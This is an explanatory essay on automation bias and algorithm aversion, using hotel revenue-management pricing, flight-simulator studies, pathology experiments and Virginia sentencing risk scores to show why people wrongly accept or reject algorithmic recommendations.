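# Automation bias and human overrides of algorithmic recommendations

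## Recommendations, overrides and the two kinds of error

A hotel manager opens a revenue management system, software that forecasts demand and recommends room prices. A double room for a Friday three weeks away is on sale at €120, and the system recommends €140. The manager can accept the recommendation, enter another price, or do nothing, which leaves the price at €120.

In many organisations, an algorithm recommends a decision and a person has the final say. The economists Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, list hiring, bail decisions, the allocation of public funds and pricing as examples. The person can err by accepting a wrong recommendation or replacing a right one. Psychologists and engineers first studied both errors in cockpits and industrial plants, where the machine's output was an alarm or a control action. Economists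 have since looked for them in ordinary commercial decisions. Hotel pricing is convenient to study because the recommended price, the final price and the bookings are all recorded.

### Accepting, overriding and doing nothing

A *recommendation* is an algorithm's proposed decision, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. An *override* is a person's choice to replace the recommendation with a different decision. *Adherence* is the share of recommendations that people carry out as given.

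Inaction is hard to classify in this scheme. If a manager never sees the recommendation to charge €140, the room stays at €120 and adherence falls, although nobody has overridden anything. In *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (2022), Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied midsized European hotels where the recommendations were not binding and managers adjusted prices with a delay. The published version of *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) attributes such frictions to adjustment costs, meaning the time and attention it takes to change a decision. A low adherence figure may therefore mean that managers disagreed with the algorithm, or just that they were too busy to respond.

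A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve, or can change, each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a human *on* the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Delegation* means letting the algorithm's decision take effect without human approval. If the hotel's system publishes €140 by itself and the manager reads a summary on Monday, the hotel has delegated the price, even though the manager still supervises the system in some sense.

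### Four outcomes

Here, a recommendation is right if no available alternative would have done better, and wrong otherwise. Prices are wrong by degrees, but a yes-or-no version is enough to define the terms. If the manager responds to a recommendation, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The manager accepts | The manager overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Good decision | Under-reliance: a good decision lost |
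| **The recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance: a bad decision let through | Error caught, if the replacement is right |

*Over-reliance* is accepting a recommendation that the person should reject, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that the person should accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure both, uses the terms the same way.

Over-reliance is an outcome, and one possible cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over available contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the bias similarly and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Suppose €140 is too high because the organisers of a trade fair have cancelled it and told nobody. A manager who accepts €140 has relied on a wrong recommendation, but this is no sign of bias because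 the manager had no contrary evidence. It would be a sign of bias if the manager had read a cancellation notice that morning and accepted €140 anyway.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, separates two errors that automation bias can produce. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, either without checking it against other available information or despite that information. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Commission errors belong in the bottom left cell of the table, but omission errors have no cell because there was no recommendation to accept or override. For example, if the forecast misses a marathon that is about to fill the town, and the manager sees no prompt and leaves the room at €120, the hotel loses money that no tally of accepted and overridden recommendations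 will show.

Some researchers want a stricter test of bias than the bottom left cell provides. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on computational pathology, describes a measure that counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then gave way to a wrong output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) builds a full set of outcomes on the same idea. It covers people with a correct first answer who get wrong advice and people with a wrong first answer who get correct advice, and in each case they can keep or abandon that answer. This comes closer to showing how the advice affected the decision, but people have to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Experimenters can arrange that. Hotels mostly can't, because the pricing screen shows €140 straight away and nobody learns what the manager would have charged without it.

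*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm that performs better overall than the alternative, whereas under-reliance can occur in a single decision. A manager who overrides one sound price has under-relied once, perhaps for a sensible reason. Setting every price by hand, even after seeing that the system's prices earn more, would be algorithm aversion. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts algorithm aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of one spectrum. That seems too simple a description of individual behavior, since one manager can make many errors of both kinds, as a worked count shows.

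### A thousand recommendations

In a hypothetical example, four managers each respond to the same 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error.

| Manager | Overrides | Wrong ones caught | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 180 |
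| C | 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Manager A accepts every recommendation and makes 100 errors. Manager B catches the most wrong recommendations but also makes the most errors, because 140 of B's 200 overrides change prices that were fine. Manager C overrides far less often than B, nearly always with good reason, and makes 60 errors.

Managers C and D both override 6% of recommendations and adhere to 94%. Compared with A, C makes 40 fewer errors and D makes 20 more. The override rate alone therefore does not show whether overriding is good. Judging C and D also requires knowing how many of each manager's 60 overrides were of wrong recommendations, so there must be some way to find out which recommendations were wrong.

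Splitting the errors by type helps, but it can obscure the total. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, calculate one error rate for cases in which the automated aid is wrong and another for cases in which it is right. Manager B's rates are 40% and about 16%, and Manager C's are 50% and about 1%. B looks better on the wrong recommendations and somewhat worse on the right ones, so a reader could easily miss that B makes three times as many errors as C. There are nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so even a modest rate of needless overriding produces many errors.

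The same arithmetic complicates the idea of *appropriate reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* presents as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Manager A fails this test, because accepting every recommendation is mere compliance, however accurate the system is. Manager B partly passes, since B overrides wrong recommendations nearly four times as often as right ones. Yet the hotel would do better with A, because bad advice is rare and B has only some ability to spot it.

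Other researchers measure the final result instead of the two rates. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that test whether a person and a system together decide better than the person alone. A hotel that already owns the system has at least as much reason to test whether the pair decides better than the system alone, which is the comparison with manager A.

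Both assumptions behind the table can fail. A manager may be right to distrust €140 but replace it with €160 when the best price was €110. If only 25 of C's 50 catches led to the right price, C would make 85 errors, which is still fewer than A. If only ten did, C would make 100 errors, and overriding would not have reduced the total.

The table also gives every error the same weight, though some do more harm than others. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives an example. A community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, but if she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times the harm of rejecting a right one, manager A's total is 500 and manager B's is 340. B came last on the plain count but now does better than A, who accepts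 everything.

### Where the ideas came from

Much of the worry about human approval goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Usually the operator's job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

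Taking over requires skills that automation has stopped the operator from practising. An expert who has spent months monitoring may control the plant like a novice and make it oscillate around its target. Operators also learn how the plant behaves through use and feedback, which Bainbridge doubts classroom teaching can replace. To take over, they also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

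Watching is no easier. Bainbridge, citing earlier research on vigilance, says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy readings without taking them in.

Bainbridge describes a firm that installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. She asks which decision the firm should accept when the two differ, given that human judgement was not good enough to make the decision. She calls the operator's monitoring job "an impossible task".

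This argument is strong when the operator has only the information the computer has. It is weaker when the operator has *private information*, meaning relevant information that the algorithm lacks. A manager who has just taken a call from a coach company cancelling 40 rooms can tell that €140 is too high without recomputing the demand forecast. Garcia and colleagues give such "soft information" as one benefit of leaving people the final decision. When the manager has none, Bainbridge's objection still applies, and it is hard to see what the approval adds.

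Bainbridge also knew of the opposite failure, at an automated plant where night-shift operators went back to manual control unless managers stayed to watch them. She connected this with the importance of skill to workers, which assures them that they can take over if they have to and is a large part of their standing at work.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the two failures *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation, and they say false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated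 controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. This is very close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks, and Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

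Dzindolet and colleagues credit the term "automation bias" to Mosier and Skitka, who used it in 1996 to mean the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is an effort-saving rule of thumb, and following the machine is often a good one, but it leads to errors when the machine is wrong and the person has stopped checking. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that this shortcut cannot explain disuse, the rejection of sound recommendations, because someone who relies on the machine's answer to save effort would not ignore that answer when it appears on the screen.

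## Why people accept wrong recommendations

One reason people accept wrong recommendations is the effort-saving shortcut that Mosier and Skitka described. People may also be distracted, adjust their own estimates toward the number on the screen, or feel less responsible for a decision because a machine was involved. A hotel manager who accepts a recommended price of €140 for a room that should cost €110 could be doing so for any of these reasons, or may have sensibly decided that checking the price was not worth the time.

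### Effort, attention, anchoring and responsibility

A manager who has to price a room for Friday without a recommendation must look at something, such as the bookings so far or the events calendar. If the system recommends €140, the manager only has to decide whether that price seems wrong, and can do so without looking at any evidence. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, explain why people are tempted to do this with a framework from survey research, where one person often verifies an existing classification. People try to save effort, rely on rules of thumb and are less critical of sources they like. They also expect a system's output to follow some logic, so a manager who finds €140 surprisingly high may assume that it reflects something in the bookings when the real cause is a faulty forecast.

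Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, say that people follow bad advice because they overlook cues to the error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Both can happen even when people look at the evidence. The manager may read that the trade fair has been cancelled and decide that the forecast must already allow for it. Or the manager may scroll past the notice without taking it in, much as Bainbridge's operators copied readings into a log without noticing what they were.

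Psychologists use *complacency* for the decline in monitoring that often follows automation. Researchers had usually studied it separately from automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. Complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a manager with a queue at reception stops looking at the booking data behind the prices. This lapse can cause an omission error if the system fails to account for the marathon, or a commission error if it recommends a bad price.

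In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute errors after incorrect advice to automation bias and errors after missing advice to complacency. They examined the first failure after a long run of correct operation, which encourages people to stop checking. The pattern of past failures also seems to matter. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces a similar effect in a simple neural-network simulation of an operator. Kahn and colleagues call the result paradoxical, but it is less so if people are deciding where to direct their attention, because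 they have little reason to monitor a system that is rarely wrong.

Numerical recommendations can also influence people who do think for themselves. *Anchoring* is the disproportionate influence of the first piece of information a person receives. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study, describes a common way to measure how far advice moves an estimate, the *weight of advice*:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

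The weight a person gives to advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it fully. A hotel manager who would have charged €110, sees a recommendation of €140 and settles on €125 has a weight of 15/30, or 0.5. The hotel would record €125 as an override, even though the manager moved halfway to the recommended price. If €110 was right, the final price still contains half of the recommendation's error.

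Moving toward advice can be rational, because the average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually more accurate than either one. A weight of about 0.5 on the advice can therefore be reasonable, but people give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3 on average, which is too little. Anchoring does harm when people still give a lot of weight to advice that should get little.

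People may make less effort when they feel that a machine shares responsibility for the result, as they may in a group when nobody can tell who did what. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of glass cockpits, in which screens replace most of the dials. Varying how far the pilots had to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This was a post hoc analysis, so it may only show that careful pilots also describe themselves as accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there, so people's later explanations of why they accepted a recommendation may be unreliable.

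In an experiment on crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared pairs with people working alone. Pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to indicate (omission errors) and to follow directives that contradicted other information (commission errors). Two people who check independently should catch more problems than one person would, so either each member of a pair checked less or both tended to miss the same things. Training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, presumably because it is easier to teach people to doubt an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

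### When not checking is reasonable

None of this makes every unchecked recommendation a mistake. Checking takes time, and it pays only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 2% of price recommendations are wrong, a check catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each catch saves €200. The average check is then worth 0.02 × 0.60 × €200 = €2.40. If it takes three minutes of work at €60 an hour, it costs €3, and the manager should leave it.

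Checking all 1,000 recommendations would cost the hotel €3,000 and prevent €2,400 of the €4,000 it would otherwise lose to 20 wrong prices. The hotel would therefore be €600 better off if the manager checked none. An auditor who looked only at the 20 wrong prices would probably call the manager complacent.

The margin is small, though. Checking breaks even when 2.5% of recommendations are wrong, and few managers could tell an error rate of 2% from one of 3%. The calculation also favors checking, because it assumes that a check never leads the manager to override a correct price. If the manager overrides 1% of correct prices and loses €100 each time, the expected loss per check is 0.98 × 0.01 × €100, or €0.98, which reduces the value of a check from €2.40 to €1.42.

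New information can change whether a recommendation is worth checking. Suppose the manager hears that the trade fair may be cancelled, which raises the chance that €140 is wrong to 50%. The same three-minute check is now worth €60, so accepting €140 without checking is hard to defend, though it was reasonable that morning.

People who habitually skip checks may also become worse at spotting errors because they lose practice, as Bainbridge described. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using AI support. Each decision to skip a check can be sensible even as the manager slowly gets worse at checking. A calculation that considers only one recommendation omits this loss of skill.

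Accepting a wrong recommendation is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself, unless the person already had the contrary evidence and didn't need to search for it. It would also suggest bias if people didn't check more often when errors became more likely or more serious. Experimenters can also give the same task to people with and without the automated aid. If those with the aid do worse and gain nothing elsewhere, they are relying on it too much.

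*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports what became the founding experiment on the subject. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and the rest had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students without it performed better, and Aviation Today reports that the aided students' response rates did not come close to theirs. The aided students made both omission and commission errors.

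This result is difficult to explain as a sensible way to save effort, because an extra source of information left people worse off. But it isn't conclusive, because the students lost nothing if they missed an event in a simulator, so even glancing at a gauge may not have seemed worth the trouble. Students also lack the experience from which a pilot might learn when an aid tends to fail.

### Effort and time pressure

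Beck and colleagues tested the role of effort. They paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors in some. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

Workers who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through, as would be expected if they were avoiding the extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment for the drop in corrections but do not mention accuracy, which makes the result look worse than it was.

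Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working system. If only one in ten had been wrong, most of the corrections that the extra effort might discourage would have been needless, and the requirement might well have improved accuracy.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect. Whether the first three figures each worker saw were all correct or all wrong also had no consistent effect. This second result fits poorly with Bengio and colleagues' statement that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. Three errors in a row are a good reason to check harder, so the lack of a consistent response could be a sign of bias, or the workers could already have been checking every figure as well as they could.

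The types of error that workers missed support the second explanation. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't understand the rules can examine a wrong figure carefully and still accept it. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

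*Stuck on Suggestions* includes a baseline of unaided judgements. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer in line with the AI's. In another 29, an expert switched from wrong to right. Average accuracy still improved with AI because many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing 25%, a change these counts don't include.

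Experts switched to a wrong answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. However, the countdown raised their measured reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale similar to the weight of advice. The wrong switches also ended up further from the truth under time pressure, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. This difference is less certain than the increase in reliance and could easily be chance, because each group had 19 cases and the results varied widely in both.

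In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. The AI's influence was weaker when its advice was poor, but did not disappear. Both this result and the 7% probably overstate that influence, because no group repeated the task without the AI. Experts who look at the same image two weeks apart sometimes change their answer without any advice, and a careful second estimate will tend to be close to any reasonably accurate one, including the AI's. But the 7% is a share of all judgements, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone, so the rate among cases where it could mislead must have been higher.

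### Expertise and attitudes to AI

Experience seemed to protect the pathologists from accepting wrong advice. Across four bands of experience, from under five years of practice to more than fifteen, reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower with each step up. Experts who felt surer of their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less, while those who felt sure during the round with AI relied on it more. But lower reliance helps only when the advice is bad, because an experienced pathologist who discounts the AI will also miss some of its good corrections.

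Kahn and colleagues studied training rather than years of practice. In 2025 they ran an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, repeating one done in 2022 with members of the public in nine countries. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

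The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The experiment covers only commission errors, because participants could not correct an answer before receiving advice.

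Cadets also responded to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. People deciding sensibly whether to trust advice should respond to its likely accuracy, and on this measure only the cadets did.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may be responsible, but the groups also differed in nationality, sex and the year of the survey. Cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52%. In the regression, being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, but practice scores and background in AI did not. If knowledge of AI explained the difference, background in AI should have been a predictor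 too.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public made the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice, at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1% of trials). They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice. However, they count advice as followed only if the person switches answers, and the totals seem to include every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore come from people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

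Studies conflict on whether people's attitudes towards AI predict their acceptance of wrong recommendations. About 1,230 of the workers in the annotation experiment had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance. In the aircraft experiment, however, trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

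The aircraft experiment had fewer observations, which may have hidden a modest effect. The surveys may also have measured different things. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public, with 79.5% net agreement that it is exciting, against 61.6%. But they tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public tended to agree. People can be enthusiastic about a technology and still expect it to be wrong quite often, and how carefully they check it should depend on the error rate they expect.

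Much of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, since participants in the aircraft experiment changed their answers nearly as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI. The matched public sample did so in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. For cadets the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although Kahn and colleagues note that differences between the types of adviser were significant in the full public sample of 9,000.

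## Why people reject sound recommendations

People also reject sound recommendations. The manager may see the recommended price of €140, decide that it is too high for the weekend and enter €120, although €140 was the best price. Saving effort can't explain this, because accepting the recommendation would have been easier. The manager may have overridden it because they remember the last time the system got a price wrong.

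### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this explanation in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and forecast real MBA students' class rank, as a percentile, from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they were. Others saw the model's results for 15 students, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then had to choose either their own forecasts or the model's to determine their bonus for all ten of the next students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

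In five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen a model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly put them off their own forecasts. The pattern held when people ranked US states by airline passengers, and when they chose between the model and another participant. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's results and the human forecaster's, 610 saw the model do better, yet people who had seen both were among the least likely to choose the model.

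In the first experiment, the model's forecasts of a student's percentile were off by about 22 points on average, compared with about 27 for participants' forecasts. In the airline task, the model was off by a little over four places and people by more than eight. The average participant in the first experiment would have earned $1.78 by choosing the model, compared with $1.38 by using their own forecasts.

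Participants had good reason to think less of the model once they had seen its forecasts. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. People who had watched it still expected about 15. Betting on themselves instead was a mistake, because they placed only about two states correctly. Even among participants who rated the model as closer to perfect than themselves, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

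A hotel manager could easily reject a pricing system's sound recommendations after seeing one fail. If a room stays empty at the recommended €140, nobody finds out whether the manager's own price of €120 would have filled it.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often trust an algorithm more than a person. They asked 202 participants to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them the advice "163 pounds" and let them guess again. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the rest read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. Participants also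 favoured the algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected participants to favour advice from people.

The advice averaged the guesses of 415 people and was only a pound off, but both groups still gave it too little weight. People can therefore prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still rely on it too little.

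The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants also chose the model more often than a human when they had seen no results, as Logg and colleagues point out. But seeing mistakes doesn't always turn people against a machine. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Dijkstra in which people kept favouring a computer system's advice after seeing it err.

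People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whether they compare it with another adviser or with themselves. Most people give anyone's advice less weight than their own opinion, so a person who rejects an algorithm may be trusting their own judgement too much. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, although these results come from separate experiments. Trust in oneself can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model err also made people favour the stranger over it.

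Expertise also reduces reliance. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. The experienced pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave the AI less weight.

A hotel manager sees the system's failures, compares its price with their own and has years of experience, so the aversion experiments are the better guide to how managers behave. But those experiments have an important limitation, because their participants knew nothing that the model didn't.

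More recent evidence also gives little support to the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people split about equally between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. Participants simply chose between the two, so the findings may not predict what people do with a recommendation at work.

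### Confidence, opacity and the wish to take part

Dietvorst and colleagues' second experiment shows how overconfidence can lead people to reject a model's forecasts. Some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5 percentiles. They rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67 under the other payment rules, while their confidence in the model hardly changed. They were also less likely to choose the model, which was a mistake because the wider target was easier for the model to hit as well.

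Confidence is more reasonable when a person has private information, but people don't always use it well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, and they were less likely to release defendants whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but the study suggests that extra information justifies an override only if the person can tell which parts of it matter.

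Opaque recommendations are harder to judge. Suppose a coach company has cancelled 40 rooms and the hotel's pricing system still recommends €140. If the system doesn't show what went into its forecast, the manager can't tell whether €140 already allows for the cancellation. Lowering the price is right if it doesn't, but counts the cancellation twice if it does. Some distrust is therefore reasonable, though checking the bookings would be better if the system lets the manager see them. Explaining the algorithm may not increase acceptance. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that transparency could reassure people or could make it obvious that the algorithm will sometimes be wrong.

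People may also reject a recommendation because they want to stay involved in the decision. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that aversion is stronger among those whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Changing a sound price just to feel involved is a mistake from the hotel's point of view, but less obviously so for a manager whose job depends on being seen to contribute. Setting some prices by hand also preserves the skill that Bainbridge feared operators would lose.

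### Judges who ignored a risk score

Court decisions provide evidence from outside the laboratory, with far more at stake than a small bonus. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for sentencing drug, larceny and fraud offences. The score added up points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison sentence, such as probation. The state set the cut-off to identify the lowest-risk quarter of offenders, and judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

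Judges followed 44% of these recommendations. The box still affected sentencing. Defendants who narrowly missed the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly met it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Judges did not decide sentences alone, since most cases ended in guilty pleas and prosecutors had a large say.

Many departures from the score favoured young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine added for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from incarceration than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. The chance of incarceration for the young rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with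 the 15 it would have risen if judges had always followed the tool.

The abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), calls such departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". A judge who believes that a 20-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old can accept the risk score as accurate and still reject the recommendation, which is reasonable because the algorithm measures only risk. It is harder to defend the finding that, among defendants above the cut-off, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare black defendants than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence.

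Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges departed from the tool because they could predict risk better. They built a second risk score with a more flexible statistical method, and it did not predict when judges would depart from the first one. This suggests that the judges were not better at predicting risk, but the evidence is not strong, because a score built from court records can't include what a judge learns from watching a defendant.

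Fear of blame is another motive. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The same asymmetry could affect a hotel manager. Suppose that accepting a certain kind of recommendation gains the hotel €20 nine times out of ten and loses €100 the tenth time. The average gain is 0.9 × €20 − 0.1 × €100, or €8, so accepting is better for the hotel. But if the owner complains about the losses and never notices the gains, the manager is safer rejecting every such recommendation, even though the hotel forgoes an average of €8 each time.

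Fear of blame can also encourage people to accept recommendations. Virginia had a separate score for sex offenders, which could lengthen the recommended sentence but not shorten it. After the state adopted it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges could point to a low score if the public objected to a lenient sentence. They didn't test this directly, but it fits what judges told them.

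In Virginia, the risk score for nonviolent offenders lost influence over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and most later estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants from jail or prison in the early years, but 35–40% by 2017. They may have forgotten their training or learned that the tool wasn't much use. Among offenders who stayed out of custody, the score explained less than 2% of the variation in reoffending, though reoffending was about 14 percentage points more common in the highest-scoring tenth than in the lowest. One judge told other researchers who asked about the tool, "I also don't go to psychics". Giving the score little weight is defensible, but ignoring it altogether throws away some information.

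### Does low influence rule out automation bias?

The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial of 1,891 cases, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first field trial of its kind. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, in pretrial release decisions. Judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without the tool.

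The trial is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because the algorithm may not have been better than the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in one of the analyses, the recommendations misclassified more cases than judges' unaided decisions did and were unnecessarily harsh in imposing cash bail. The judges may therefore have been right to reject 30% of the recommendations.

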